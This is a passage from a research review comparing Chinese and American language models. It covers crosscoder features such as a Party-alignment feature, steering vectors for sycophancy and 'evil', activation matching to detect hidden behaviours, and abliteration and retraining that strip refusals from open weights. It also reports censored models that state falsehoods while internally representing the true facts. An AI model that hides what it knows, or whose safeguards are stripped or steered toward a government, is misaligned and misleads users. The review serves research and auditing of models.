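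| Feature | Exclusive to | Found in the ordinary crosscoder | Runs of the reserved version, out of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Party alignment | Qwen | Yes | 5 |
| Chinese "debt trap" lending | Qwen | No | 3 |
| Taiwan's status | Qwen | No | 2 |
| Hong Kong's status | Qwen | No | 2 |
| American exceptionalism | Llama | No | 4 |

The Party feature is the most reliable result, although it matched only loosely between runs. In one run its description covered Taiwan, Tibet, the Dalai Lama and Tiananmen, and in another it covered authoritarian governments in general, especially communist ones. The feature counted as American exceptionalism in the 3 percent run was mostly about political rhetoric. All five runs used the same two models and the same kind of text, so they test the method's stability but can't show whether other Chinese models have a Party feature.

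Jiralerspong and Bricken also compared OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B with DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B and again found a Party feature in the Chinese model. This isn't independent evidence from another Chinese case, because DeepSeek built that model on Qwen3-8B.

The researchers also found a feature that makes GPT-OSS, an American model, refuse to reproduce copyrighted text. When they strengthened it, the model refused to give a recipe for a peanut butter and jelly sandwich on copyright grounds. When they suppressed it, the model tried to write out song lyrics but mostly made them up, so here too, stopping a refusal didn't produce accurate text. Earlier work had led the researchers to expect political features, but they hadn't known about this difference. They didn't look for the feature in Llama, so it may reflect OpenAI's policy more than a national difference.

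### What "exclusive" means here

The share of exclusive features doesn't measure how different the models are. Jiralerspong and Bricken set it at 5 percent before training, and training would have pushed the crosscoder to use however many exclusive features they reserved. If they had reserved 20 percent, a reader could wrongly conclude that the models differ four times as much.

Many of the reserved features aren't really exclusive. Both models' sets included features for hacking instructions, sexually explicit text and violence, which make up 157 of the 251 flagged features in Qwen and 272 of the 351 in Llama. The two models refuse such requests in similar ways, so the researchers suspect that these features are false positives or that the models reach the same behaviour by different internal routes. They found no such overlap in the political features. Llama's set had none for alignment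 with Beijing, and Qwen's had none for American exceptionalism.

To check exclusivity without relying on the crosscoder, they trained a linear map from one model's activations to the other's. They used it to translate a feature's direction, steered each model with its own version, and had Claude rate how similar the effects were from 1 to 5:

exclusivity = 6 − similarity

The main political features in the Llama–Qwen comparison all received the maximum score of 5, but so did Llama's features for hiking trails and winter weather and Qwen's features for leap years and building materials. Another Llama feature that scored 5 made Llama talk about floating islands, while the translated version made Qwen repeat phrases about "the user" until the text became meaningless. Qwen surely has some representation of islands, so a high score can simply mean that the translation failed. This makes the Party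 feature's score of 5 much weaker evidence of a real difference between the models.

Jiralerspong and Bricken therefore claim only that Qwen has a direction for Party alignment with no direct linear counterpart in Llama, and they say that Llama may still have the concept. Anthropic's summary makes the stronger claim that the feature is absent from the American models.

Both comparisons also lack a same-country baseline. Each pairs a Chinese model with an American one, so we don't know how many exclusive features two American models would show, or whether one of those features might be about the Chinese Communist Party. Comparing Llama with Google's Gemma, and Qwen with GLM, using the same method would make the national comparison much easier to interpret.

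### A vector for flattery that works in both models

The same experiment produced evidence that the models are alike. To check that the shared part of the dictionary matched concepts, Jiralerspong and Bricken tried to move a character trait from Llama to Qwen. Without using the crosscoder, they first found a direction in Llama for sycophancy, the tendency to flatter users and agree with them. The most similar feature in the dictionary had a cosine similarity of only 0.38 with this direction, so they weren't simply moving a feature the crosscoder had already matched.

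They then selected the ten shared features whose directions in Llama were closest to the sycophancy vector *v*ᴬ and averaged the same features' directions in Qwen, giving more weight to the closer ones:

*v*ᴮ = Σ *w*ᵢ *d*ᵢᴮ / Σ *w*ᵢ

The weight *w*ᵢ is the cosine similarity between *d*ᵢᴬ and *v*ᴬ. The result was scaled to the length of the original vector. Adding this scaled vector to Qwen's activations made Qwen flatter the user in much the same way as Llama.

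Two other traits, hallucination and evil, transferred. The hallucination vector made both models invent Nobel Prize winners. The evil vector made Llama dark and nihilistic, and Qwen manipulative. The ten features behind the translated sycophancy vector are fairly ordinary, and include emotional first-person language, sarcasm, marketing copy and chatbot greetings. The two companies' models seem to share enough of these features for a vector from one to work in the other.

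This supports the idea that the two models share a conceptual base. It doesn't show that they are equally sycophantic without steering, since a vector can bring out a trait that a model rarely displays. The researchers also gave example answers rather than measured rates, and they transferred traits only from Llama to Qwen.

Sycophancy transferred and the Party feature didn't, but the researchers translated the two differently, so the results don't establish that character is shared and politics is national. They translated sycophancy through the crosscoder's shared features. They couldn't do this for the Party feature because it has no direction in Llama, so they used the linear map, which also failed on floating islands. Using the same map for both would be a fairer comparison.

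### Fitting Qwen's base model to its chat version

Llama and Qwen had both been through post-training before the comparison, so the crosscoder can't show where the Party feature came from. Anthropic says it could result from deliberate training or arise unintentionally from the data. Comparing Qwen's base and chat versions would help, but in preliminary tests the new crosscoder had trouble with such pairs.

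Haselhorst and colleagues used a different method for that comparison, activation-matched fine-tuning. They trained Qwen2.5's base model to reproduce the chat model's activations on roughly 10,000 ordinary prompts. They then gave both models new prompts and added up the remaining differences over the layers:

mismatch(*x*) = Σ ‖*h*(base, fitted) − *h*(chat)‖

If the chat model does something special on a subject missing from the ordinary prompts, the fitted model could not have learned it, so the mismatch should be large. The method therefore doesn't require knowing in advance what the behaviour is.

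The researchers tested 518 groups of ten prompts each. For Qwen, the group on politically sensitive Chinese topics had the largest mismatch, 4.4 standard deviations above the average for harmless prompts. For the base and chat versions of Llama 2, that group's mismatch was below the harmless average, so fitting a base model to a chat model doesn't always produce the gap seen in Qwen. Together with Bladon and Bent's result on the same generation of Qwen, this makes post-training a likely source of at least part of Qwen's political behaviour.

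The method can't show how deep that behaviour goes. Qwen's chat model may just be preparing to refuse or answer cautiously, and Haselhorst and colleagues acknowledge that ordinary differences in how models handle refusals can also cause a mismatch. They don't claim that Alibaba installed the behaviour deliberately. The signal was also modest, at 5 standard deviations on a second set of sensitive prompts, using a measure based on angles. Models deliberately given hidden behaviours scored between 7 and 205 on prompts that triggered them.

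The DeepSeek result is harder to interpret. The appendix reports that the same group of Chinese topics ranked in the top 5 percent for DeepSeek's 7-billion-parameter base model. If a base model already behaves unusually on these topics, the cause must precede post-training, and perhaps lies in the pretraining text. That would suggest the opposite of the Qwen result.

However, the appendix describes the set-up inconsistently. It introduces both Chinese models under test as base models, but for Qwen it then describes a base model fitted to a chat model. The DeepSeek base model may therefore have been the model under test or only the starting point for the fitting. In either case the signal was weak, at 1.8 standard deviations by one measure and 0.9 by the other, and the relevant groups didn't rank in the top ten. This result isn't good evidence for or against censorship in DeepSeek's pretraining.

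### Whether separately trained models converge

Haselhorst and colleagues rely on the Platonic Representation Hypothesis. Huh and colleagues proposed it in a 2024 paper, which argued that independently trained models converge towards similar representations. If this is right, similar training could lead Chinese and American models to organise what they learn in similar ways, even when their developers share no weights.

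Researchers can test this by comparing the distances between texts' activations within each model, since the coordinates are too arbitrary to compare number by number. If a text about bread is closer to one about cakes than to one about tax law in both models, the models are similar in that respect. Another method, model stitching, uses a simple map like the one in the exclusivity test. Studies that Haselhorst and colleagues cite found that such a map can often align quite different models.

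Their own work includes a small test across countries. They took two versions of Qwen2.5-7B that they had trained to behave badly under certain conditions, and tried to match them with Meta's Llama-3.1-8B instead of another Qwen. Llama's activations have 4,096 numbers and Qwen's have 3,584, so they also trained a map between the two. They compared only one layer, about three quarters of the way through the models.

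The fitted Llama still matched Qwen better on ordinary prompts than on those that triggered the hidden behaviour. The gap was 3 to 4 standard deviations, compared with 7 to 10 when the reference was a Qwen model. So an American model can learn to imitate a Chinese model's activations well enough to reveal what is unusual about that model, though a closely related model does this better. This only partly supports convergence, because the researchers changed Llama's weights to get the match, and showing that models can be made similar is weaker evidence than finding them already similar.

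The sycophancy transfer is better evidence in that respect, because Jiralerspong and Bricken did not change either model's weights. But their dictionary captured only about 82 percent of the variation in the activations, and the rest could contain further similarities or differences. The sycophancy transfer and the attempt to match Llama to Qwen also involved only models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. When Lindsey and colleagues trained one crosscoder on three models of different sizes, the smallest model's middle layers had a different pattern of features from those of the two larger models. Results for small models may therefore not hold for the much larger ones that companies deploy.

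Even if the models converged, national differences could remain in what Frank calls routing. If a Chinese developer removes most critical accounts from its corpus, there is also less reason to expect its model to converge with an American one on those subjects. A crosscoder trained on the base versions of Llama and Qwen would test this more directly, because any Party feature it found would have to predate post-training.

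## Removing political censorship from open weights and what remains

Several companies and researchers have tried to remove national tuning from Chinese models with open weights. If the tuning were superficial, removing it would leave an ordinary model. Refusals have usually been easy to remove, but few of these groups have checked whether slanted answers disappear too, and those that did found that much of the slant remained.

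### Two American versions of DeepSeek-R1

The best-known attempt is R1 1776, a version of DeepSeek-R1 that Perplexity, an American AI search company, trained further and released in February 2025. According to Perplexity's announcement, *r1-1776*, human experts listed about 300 topics that the Chinese Communist Party censors. To build the training data, Perplexity then developed a classifier to recognise these topics in several languages, and used it to find 40,000 prompts from users who had agreed to let the company train on them.

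The harder part was finding factual answers with valid reasoning. Perplexity hasn't disclosed where it got them, according to The Decoder's *Perplexity AI removes Chinese censorship from Deepseek R1*. If another model wrote them, R1 1776 could have learned some of the facts from that model, so its uncensored answers wouldn't prove that R1 already contained those facts.

Perplexity's main example is a question about how Taiwan's independence might affect Nvidia's share price. R1 replied that Taiwan has been part of China since ancient times and predicted peaceful reunification under the Party's leadership. R1 1776 predicted that the shares would plummet and explained how much Nvidia depends on Taiwanese chip factories.

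To test R1 1776 more widely, Perplexity put together over 1,000 questions on sensitive subjects. Human annotators and language models judged how likely the model was to evade the questions or give "overly sanitized" answers. Perplexity reports that R1 1776 discusses these subjects freely and matches R1 in mathematics and reasoning. The company also claims that the model is "unbiased", but a test of evasion can't show this because a frank answer can still be wrong or slanted.

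Microsoft released its own version of R1, MAI-DS-R1, in April 2025. According to the model card, Microsoft trained R1 on 110,000 safety examples from the public Tulu 3 collection and about 350,000 multilingual examples on subjects where R1 had shown bias. R1 itself generated the reasoning and answers for both sets, according to the Azure listing. This makes MAI-DS-R1 better evidence than R1 1776 that the facts were already in R1's weights, since R1's own answers couldn't supply facts that R1 lacked.

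Microsoft tested the model on 3,300 prompts in 11 languages, all on subjects that R1 blocked. It answered 99.3 percent of them, the same share as R1 1776. (The model card lists this as the share "blocked," evidently by mistake.) On a separate set of 320 harmful requests, it produced less harmful content than either R1 or R1 1776. Microsoft had reduced both political refusals and harmful output in the same project, which fits the earlier evidence that political and safety refusals are largely separate inside a model.

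Perplexity says that removing the censorship did not affect R1's core reasoning, but Microsoft reports that R1 1776 became significantly worse at mathematics problems in Chinese. Each company was testing its own product, and Microsoft had an interest in showing that its version was better. Microsoft also warns in its model card that its model may retain biases from R1. Its test of blocked subjects measured whether answers were relevant, so a slanted answer could still score well.

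### Refusals that returned when the weights were rounded

R1 1776 also showed that such a repair can be fragile. *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models* (Rager, Wendler and colleagues, 2025) introduces a tool that searches for subjects a model refuses to discuss. The tool gets the model to list sensitive subjects, then tests each one with six requests and counts it as refused if the model declines at least three. It uses the subjects it finds as starting points for further searches. On an American model whose safety training data is public, the tool found 83 percent of the 36 kinds of request the model had been trained to decline.

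The researchers tested the 70-billion-parameter version of R1 1776, which is based on Meta's Llama, with its weights stored in 16 bits each and again in 8 bits. The 8-bit version was made by quantisation, which rounds the weights to fewer possible values to save memory. The 8-bit version refused ten clusters of topics sensitive to the Communist Party, including human rights, Covid and China's political system. The 16-bit version refused none of them.

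When asked about Tiananmen, the 8-bit model skipped its reasoning and apologised that it couldn't answer, as researchers had seen DeepSeek's own models do. Perplexity's customers were affected too, because the company's API had been running the quantised version, as one of its engineers confirmed to Rager and colleagues. Perplexity had evaluated the unquantised one during development. The problem was fixed by 8 April 2025.

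Rager and colleagues didn't establish why the refusals came back. One possible explanation comes from the arithmetic of rounding. If *s* is the gap between two permitted values, quantisation replaces a weight *w* with:

*w*′ = *s* × round(*w* / *s*)

Suppose *s* is 0.01 and retraining moves one weight from 0.512 to 0.514. Both values round to 0.51, so the change is lost. If retraining moves another weight from 0.514 to 0.516, the rounded value jumps from 0.51 to 0.52, which is five times the intended change. Quantisation therefore distorts a correction made up of many small changes. The older refusal behaviour might survive the same distortion if it is more strongly encoded in the weights.

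Whatever the cause, Perplexity's training had evidently overridden this model's refusals without erasing them, and a slight loss of precision was enough to bring them back. This result comes from a single model, so other retrained models may not have the same weakness.

Rager and colleagues also tested whether skipped reasoning causes refusals. Like Cyberey and Evans, they found that a distilled R1 (the 70-billion-parameter version in their case) skipped its reasoning in almost every refusal but also in many other answers. When they forced the model to skip its reasoning on 100 harmless questions, it refused only three. Skipping made an apology more likely but was rarely enough by itself to cause a refusal.

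### Drawing suppressed facts out of Qwen3

Companies that sell an "uncensored" model mostly report how often it answers. A better test is to check its answers against known facts, as Casademunt and colleagues did in *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*. They had GPT-5.2 write 960 questions on 12 subjects sensitive in China, and collected five answers to each from Alibaba's Qwen3-32B. They kept the 100 questions with the least accurate answers, used 10 to tune their methods, and tested on the other 90.

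The researchers scored false answers lower than refusals when selecting the questions, so the test includes many questions that Qwen tends to answer falsely. It can't measure how often Qwen gives false answers in general, but it is well suited to testing whether removing refusals also removes false answers.

To get reference facts, the researchers had OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini answer each question 20 times and extracted the separate claims. They kept a claim if it appeared in at least three answers and Google's Gemini 3 Flash confirmed it, which left more than 1,500 facts. Gemini also scored each of the Qwen models' answers from 0 to 100 for honesty, based on accuracy and completeness, and checked which facts the answer mentioned or contradicted. The measure of honesty therefore depends on two American models, which could both omit the same facts.

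At least one falsehood appeared in 36.6 percent of Qwen3-32B's answers, and the model refused only 6.4 percent of the time. It gave both false and true answers to some questions. Its answers about the Uyghurs, for example, were usually false but occasionally true. The true answers are the first sign that the model has the facts.

The table shows what happened when the researchers tried different kinds of method. The smaller model is Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking, which also processes images.

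| Method | Honesty score, 32B | Answers with a falsehood, 32B | Honesty score, 8B | Answers with a falsehood, 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42.8 | 36.6% | 17.2 | 45.4% |
| System prompt asking for accuracy | 52.3 | 35.2% | 19.8 | 36.2% |
| Abliteration | 55.2 | 23.4% | 26.1 | 57.8% |
| Adding an honesty direction to the activations | 59.5 | 24.8% | 25.9 | 46.4% |
| Fine-tuning on honest answers about other subjects | 52.0 | 32.9% | 40.2 | 37.0% |
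| Supplying the start of the answer | 53.4 | 29.0% | 23.1 | 48.3% |
| Placing truthful answers to other questions in the prompt | 66.1 | 20.7% | 25.8 | 48.4% |
| Continuing plain text instead of a chat | 62.9 | 16.9% | 34.8 | 29.4% |
| GPT-4.1-mini, for comparison | 94.0 | 3.9% | 94.0 | 3.9% |

No method came close to the American model's score or eliminated falsehoods. Abliteration, which edits a model to suppress refusals, cut them from 17.6 to 0.6 percent in the smaller abliterated model, but the share of answers with a falsehood rose by 12 percentage points. The model presumably began giving false answers to some questions it used to decline.

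In the larger model, abliteration also reduced falsehoods, by 13 points. The makers of the abliterated models lightly fine-tuned them afterwards to repair any damage, so this improvement may not come entirely from the edit.

Omissions were also hard to remove. The smaller model's answers normally included 14 percent of the reference facts, and abliteration raised this only to about 25 percent. Fine-tuning on honest answers raised it to 52 percent, compared with 82 percent for GPT-4.1-mini. In ten pooled answers to each question, the fine-tuned model correctly stated 73 percent of the facts, up from 26 percent before training. None of the training examples concerned the censored subjects, so the facts must have been in the model already.

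Honesty training may not have worked by making the model honest. Fine-tuning on Alpaca, an ordinary set of instructions and answers, also made Qwen more truthful. So did filling the prompt with random earlier conversations, even ones unrelated to truthfulness. Casademunt and colleagues suggest that some of their best methods impair the model's ability to hide information rather than encourage it to be honest. If so, Qwen's censorship depends partly on the user asking a single question in the usual chat format.

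The format isn't the whole explanation. The researchers also had Qwen continue the user's side of the conversation. The larger model usually went on to answer the question, and its answers were almost always still censored.

### Larger models

Casademunt and colleagues tried two of the prompting methods on three much larger Chinese models. They didn't edit or retrain these models, so the results apply only to prompting. DeepSeek-R1-0528, a later release of R1, started with an honesty score of 15.3, which rose to 76.9 with truthful examples in the prompt and to 82.6 when the model continued plain text. Alibaba's Qwen3.5-397B, from February 2026, rose from 27.1 to 50.5 with the examples and to 75.6 when continuing plain text. MiniMax-M2.5, from another Chinese company, rose from 26.9 to 74.6 with the examples.

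The gains were larger than in either of the smaller models, so these facts don't seem any harder to elicit from large models. Falsehoods also became rarer but never disappeared. In the best result, when R1 continued plain text, 5.6 percent of responses still included a falsehood.

The researchers also considered a 70-billion-parameter Llama that DeepSeek had trained on R1's outputs, but left it out. It produced falsehoods much less often than R1, possibly because the original Llama was uncensored. The lower rate is consistent with *R1dacted*, which found little censorship in DeepSeek's distilled models. But Rager and colleagues found that the same distilled Llama refused to discuss many subjects sensitive to the Party, including Taiwan and human rights.

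Both findings can be right, since a model can refuse a question without giving a false answer. Rager's tool also searches for refusals, whereas *R1dacted* counted them in a fixed set of prompts. Distillation may have passed on R1's refusals more readily than its false answers, but testing this directly would require measuring both on the same questions.

### Recognising false answers

The Qwen models can also identify many of their own false answers. Casademunt and colleagues showed each model its earlier answers as though another model had written them, and asked it to judge whether they were accurate. They left out ambiguous answers and computed:

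balanced accuracy = (share of false answers flagged + share of true answers not flagged) / 2

Qwen3-32B flagged 80.9 percent of the false answers and 8.3 percent of the true ones. Its balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on false and true answers, was 86.3 percent, compared with 50 percent for guessing. On the same answers, GPT-4.1-mini reached 91.8 percent and the smaller Qwen reached 83.2 percent.

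The results were worse when the researchers asked the models in the same conversation whether their last answer had been inaccurate or biased. The larger model's balanced accuracy fell to 75.3 percent. The smaller one's fell to 34.4 percent, because it admitted to errors more often after true answers than after false ones. The smaller model could evidently distinguish true answers from false ones when they seemed to come from someone else, but its reports about its own answers didn't reflect this ability.

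Probes trained on simple true and false instructions that included no censored subjects reached 71.3 percent on the larger model and 82.7 percent on the smaller. The researchers take this as further evidence that the models represent whether their censored statements are true. The weakness of the classification evidence is that many of the false answers are written in official prose, and a model could learn to associate that style with falsehood without learning the facts. The facts that the models stated correctly under other methods are therefore better evidence that the knowledge survived.

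### Taiwan before and after abliteration

The status of Taiwan is partly a matter of political position, unlike facts about 1989, which can be checked against a record. To test whether abliteration changes a model's position on Taiwan, Ko compared the original and abliterated versions of Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Flash-Next and NVIDIA's Nemotron 3.5 Bolt.

He used 22 pairs of opposed statements: 16 about Taiwan's sovereignty, 3 about 1989, and 3 about other countries as controls. One statement in each pair matches the constitution and actual government of the Republic of China (Taiwan's official name) or the documented record of 1989, and the other gives Beijing's position. The models judged every statement in English, in Traditional Chinese characters and in Simplified characters. A program made the Simplified version by converting the Traditional text one character at a time, so the wording stayed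 the same.

For each pair, Ko subtracted one probability of a "yes" from the other:

score = *P*(yes to Taipei's statement) − *P*(yes to Beijing's statement)

The averages use the same scale as before, from −1 (Beijing) to +1 (Taipei). A model that answered yes to everything would score zero. The table lists the averages for Traditional Chinese, Simplified Chinese and English, in that order.

| Model | Sovereignty | 1989 |
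|---|---|---|
| Qwen, original | −0.07 / −0.36 / −0.15 | +0.09 / −0.01 / +0.06 |
| Qwen, abliterated | +0.20 / −0.15 / +0.20 | +0.52 / +0.42 / +0.67 |
| Bolt, original | +0.58 / +0.05 / +0.57 | +0.34 / +0.20 / +0.43 |
| Bolt, abliterated | +0.61 / +0.11 / +0.62 | +0.43 / +0.30 / +0.49 |

Before abliteration, Qwen refused 23 of 27 requests about 1989, and its other four answers gave the official account without saying that the army fired on civilians. After abliteration, it refused none of these requests and was much more likely to affirm that the army fired on civilians than to deny it. In Traditional characters, its average probability of saying yes to Beijing's statements, including those on 1989, also fell from 0.59 to 0.33.

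But abliteration hardly changed Qwen's agreement with the central claim that Taiwan is part of the People's Republic. The probability of agreement fell from 0.92 to 0.77 in Traditional characters, from 1.00 to 0.98 in Simplified and from 0.90 to 0.80 in English. In Simplified characters, the edited model also agreed that the events of 1989 were a "counter-revolutionary riot" with a probability of 0.60, and agreed with the opposite statement, that they were a peaceful movement, with a probability of 0.67.

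It is uncertain how much of Qwen's change comes from removing the refusal direction. The abliterated build stores 89 of its 144 edited matrices at higher precision than the original does, and precision alone can change political answers, as when 8-bit rounding brought back R1 1776's refusals. All four models tested here use 2-bit compression, which is much heavier, so the results may not hold for the full models.

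Bolt is a weaker test of abliteration because the original model had almost no refusals to remove. It refused one of 243 requests, and the edit removed only about half of the refusal direction from some of the matrices it changed. The edit mainly made the model more agreeable. Bolt's probability of saying yes rose from 0.22 to 0.51 when it was asked in Traditional characters whether Taiwan is a country, and from 0.42 to 0.60 when it was asked in the same script whether Taiwan is part of the People's Republic.

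That second change had misled Ko in a small pilot study. He had asked each question once, seen Bolt's answer flip from no to yes, and thought that abliteration was exposing a loyalty to Beijing that safety training had hidden. The paired statements in the full study didn't support this. Anyone who tests an edited model with single yes-or-no questions could make the same mistake.

### The same sentence in two scripts

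The script affected Bolt's answers far more than the edit did. The contrast noted at the start, 0.91 in Simplified characters and 0.06 in Traditional ones, slightly overstates the effect of script, because in Traditional characters Bolt also gave a probability of only 0.12 to the opposite statement, that Taiwan is not part of the People's Republic. A better measure is the gap across all 16 sovereignty pairs, which was 0.53 before the edit and 0.51 after it.

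The models' answers also depend on what Taiwan is called. When Ko replaced "Taiwan" with "the Republic of China (Taiwan)", Bolt's probability of accepting Beijing's claim in Simplified characters fell from 0.91 to 0.23. The abliterated Qwen's fell from 0.98 to 0.80 in Simplified characters and from 0.80 to 0.09 in English. Writers who follow Beijing's usage often say that Taiwan is part of China, but they seldom have reason to say this of the Republic of China, which in their view no longer exists. Ko suggests that the new wording may fall outside a formula the models have learned, or may signal a Taiwanese source, as Traditional characters do.

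If the first suggestion is right, some of the remaining stance depends more on familiar sentences than on a settled position. That doesn't explain everything, because with the new wording the gap between the scripts was still 0.49 for the original Bolt and 0.23 for the abliterated Qwen.

To find out where the difference between the scripts might come from, Ko examined 740,000 Chinese documents from FineWeb-2, a public collection of web text for pretraining. He searched the documents that mention Taiwan for terms typical of each government.

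| Documents that mention Taiwan | Simplified | Traditional |
|---|---|---|
| Number | 35,050 | 17,781 |
| Contain a term that Beijing favours | 14.5% | 3.9% |
| Contain a term for Taiwan's state institutions | 4.5% | 11.4% |

The pattern held when he compared pages with similar web addresses, so where a site is based doesn't fully explain it. As with state media in training corpora, a model trained on such text could learn to continue a sentence about Taiwan differently depending on the script it's written in. But counting vocabulary doesn't measure what the writers thought, more than 80 percent of the documents contained no marker term, and neither model is known to have been trained on FineWeb-2.

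Ko's attempt to remove the gap gives this explanation some indirect support. He computed the average difference between Bolt's activations for the two scripts and removed the part that also appeared in the control statements. The resulting direction could distinguish the scripts on new statements about Taiwan. But adding it to the activations raised the score in Simplified characters by at most 0.03, unless he made it so strong that the model failed on every subject. Ko thinks this fits a tendency learned from many passages better than a single trained behaviour such as refusal, though other kinds of edit might have worked.

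A second direction, built from answers that take Taipei's side, had a larger effect. It raised the abliterated Bolt's score by 0.04 to 0.06 on eight new pairs of statements, and reversing it at the same strength lowered the score by 0.07 to 0.11. The increase was smaller partly because the model already scored fairly high on these pairs and had less room to rise. Still, anyone who can edit a model to be less censored can use similar methods to make it favour a government.

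### Framing and evasion after the refusals are gone

The longer answers contain further traces that abliteration did not remove. The original Qwen used the phrase "an inalienable part of China" or a close variant in 166 of 243 answers, and the abliterated model did so in 115. When asked about 1989, the abliterated model sometimes used official names such as "political turmoil" as if they were ordinary terms. Bolt also used such names but attributed them to the Chinese government or to hardliners.

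Bolt had its own evasion. When Ko asked in Chinese whether it supported Taiwan's independence, both versions answered in 8 of 12 cases with one sentence saying that NVIDIA's researchers had trained it. The reply was always in Simplified characters, even when the question was in Traditional. Because it names NVIDIA, it probably comes from the company's post-training. It neither answers the question nor openly declines to, and abliteration did not remove it.

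A system prompt changed the abliterated Qwen's answers far more than abliteration did. The four sentences that moved its sovereignty scores close to +1 contained nothing about 1989, yet its scores on that subject also rose, to between +0.82 and +0.90. The prompt described the model as assisting a user in Taiwan, which may have changed its answers on other subjects that divide the two governments. Ko points out that the prompt included the facts he was testing, so the result shows that the model readily follows its instructions. He expects a prompt asserting the opposite would work as well, but he didn't test one.

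Ko's choice of reference answers also affects these results. He is a member of Taiwan's parliament and says that the constitutional position on Taipei's side of each pair is his own. Four of the 16 sovereignty pairs are at least partly about wishes or predictions, such as who should decide Taiwan's future, and a model that disagrees with Taipei on those isn't making a factual error. He published the results for each pair and for both names of the country, so readers can apply a different standard.

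He also criticises the phrase-based scoring of his earlier benchmark. Those rules and a related set worked well on the original Qwen, where 206 of the 211 answers they marked as failures did assert Beijing's position. But they also marked 89 of the original Bolt's answers as failures, and 64 of these did not assert it. Many of those 64 only reported Beijing's claim or denied it. An AI assistant classified the answers without a second rater, so the exact counts are uncertain, but they add to the doubts about the benchmark's pass rates.

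Together with the tests on Qwen3, these results distinguish two kinds of evidence that companies tend to combine. When a model starts to state facts it used to withhold, without any training on those facts, they must have survived its national tuning. The results also show that refusal is easy to undo, and people have removed safeguards against harmful requests from open weights too. Neither finding shows that the model's remaining answers are complete or free of slant.

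Perplexity could collect the missing evidence for R1 1776 fairly easily. It could give the original and retrained models the same paired statements, in English and both Chinese scripts, and check their longer answers for omitted facts. It would have to test both the full-precision version and the compressed one that customers use.

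## How models from different countries share ancestry

Perplexity and Microsoft are American companies, but DeepSeek did most of the training for the versions of R1 that they released. Such mixed ancestry is common, and it makes any comparison of "Chinese" with "American" models less clear. A developer may start from foreign weights, train on a foreign model's outputs, or collect the same web pages as developers abroad.

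### National models built on foreign weights

AI Singapore, a government-funded programme, develops SEA-LION, a family of models for Southeast Asian languages. Version 3 came in two builds, one based on Meta's Llama and the other on Google's Gemma. Version 4 starts from Qwen3-32B, according to TechNode's *Singapore’s national AI program drops Meta model and switches to Alibaba’s Qwen* (2025). The switch was partial, since Google DeepMind's *AI Singapore* describes another SEA-LION release based on Gemma 3. A later version starts from Qwen3.6-27B, according to AI Singapore's model card, *Qwen SEA LION v4.5 27B IT*.

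Alibaba trained Qwen3 on 36 trillion tokens and added 100 billion tokens of Southeast Asian text for Singapore, or about 0.3 percent as much. Late training can have more influence than its share of the text suggests, but most of what the resulting model learned came from Alibaba's original corpus. It may still answer political questions differently from Qwen3. In experiments by Casademunt and colleagues, fine-tuning Qwen3 on ordinary instructions made it somewhat more truthful about censored subjects, so regional training could have weakened the censorship without anyone intending it.

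Qwen is now the most common starting point for new derivative models. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) tracked about 1,500 open models and counted the new models developers derived from them each month. Qwen's share of new derivatives rose from 1 percent in January 2024 to 69 percent in February 2026. Llama's share peaked at 44 percent in August 2024, then fell to 11 percent. The share of European models, mainly Mistral's, fell from 58 percent in January 2024 to 4 percent.

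These figures rely on a tag that names a model's parent on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open models, so they miss derivatives whose makers omit the tag. Lambert and Brand exclude models with five or fewer downloads, but otherwise count a hobbyist's experiment the same as a model from a national programme. The shares therefore show what developers build on, but are weak evidence of which models people use.

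American companies also build products on Chinese model weights. Cursor, which makes software for programmers, based its coding model on Kimi K2.5 from the Chinese company Moonshot, according to The Decoder's *Ex-OpenAI CTO Murati's Thinking Machines drops Inkling, a 975B parameter model*.

### South Korea's dispute over models "from scratch"

South Korea tried to rule out this kind of dependence when its Ministry of Science and ICT held a contest to develop a national model. Five teams took part in the first round. Digital Today's *From scratch debate shakes Korea's sovereign AI foundation model project* reports that the ministry defined a domestic model as one whose developer carries out every step from design to pretraining, so a fine-tuned foreign model wouldn't qualify.

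Three of the five teams were soon accused of borrowing. On 1 January 2026, the head of another start-up claimed that Upstage had derived its Solar Open 100B from Zhipu's GLM-4.5-Air. He had compared the two models' LayerNorm parameters, which rescale the activations in each layer, and found them 96.8 percent similar in some sections. Asia Business Daily's *Upstage AI Plagiarism Controversy Settled* reports that Upstage held a public session the next day and opened its full training record. The accuser later apologised.

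A figure like 96.8 percent can arise without any copying. LayerNorm parameters are usually positive and cluster around a common value. Suppose they have mean μ and standard deviation σ in both models but are otherwise unrelated. Their cosine similarity is then about:

cosine ≈ μ² / (μ² + σ²)

If the spread is 18 percent of the mean, the cosine is 1 / (1 + 0.18²), or 0.97. Most other weights in a model scatter around zero, so two unrelated models would have a cosine near zero on those weights, and a high value would be much stronger evidence of copying.

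The case against Naver Cloud was stronger, because the company admitted using a vision encoder from Alibaba. A vision encoder is a separate network that turns an image into numbers the language model can process. *Naver Admits Use of Chinese AI Technology in Korea's Sovereign AI Model* (Lee, 2026) reports a cosine similarity of 99.51 percent between Naver's encoder and Qwen's. The ministry eliminated Naver on 15 January, citing the encoder's weights, according to Inven Global's *LG AI Tops Korea’s Sovereign AI Project*.

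The research firm SemiAnalysis reports that Naver had also used Qwen's audio encoder. The judges based 40 percent of each score on benchmarks, 35 percent on expert review and 25 percent on user testing, and Naver would have advanced on its score. SemiAnalysis notes in Naver's defence that the encoders are separate networks. A borrowed encoder can affect what the system recognises in a photograph, but Naver's own language model still writes the answer.

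Critics noted similarities between SK Telecom's A.X K1 and a DeepSeek model. According to Digital Today, the company replied that only the code for running the model was similar. If so, the similarities don't show that A.X K1 inherited knowledge or political tuning, because what a model has learned is in its weights. SK Telecom and Upstage advanced to the second round with LG AI Research.

### What American companies allege about distillation

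Claims that Chinese developers trained on American models' outputs are harder to check, because the evidence is mostly in the accusers' private records. *Are China's 'AI tigers' cheating?* (Liu, 2026) recounts that in 2025, after DeepSeek released R1, OpenAI said it was reviewing evidence that DeepSeek "may have improperly distilled" its models. OpenAI went further in a letter to a US House committee on 12 February 2026, claiming that Chinese companies used "third-party routers" to get around access restrictions, as quoted in Computer Weekly's *US artificial intelligence developers accuse Chinese firms of stealing their data*. The letter also describes a move from copying models' written reasoning to methods that combine synthetic data, large-scale cleaning and preference training.

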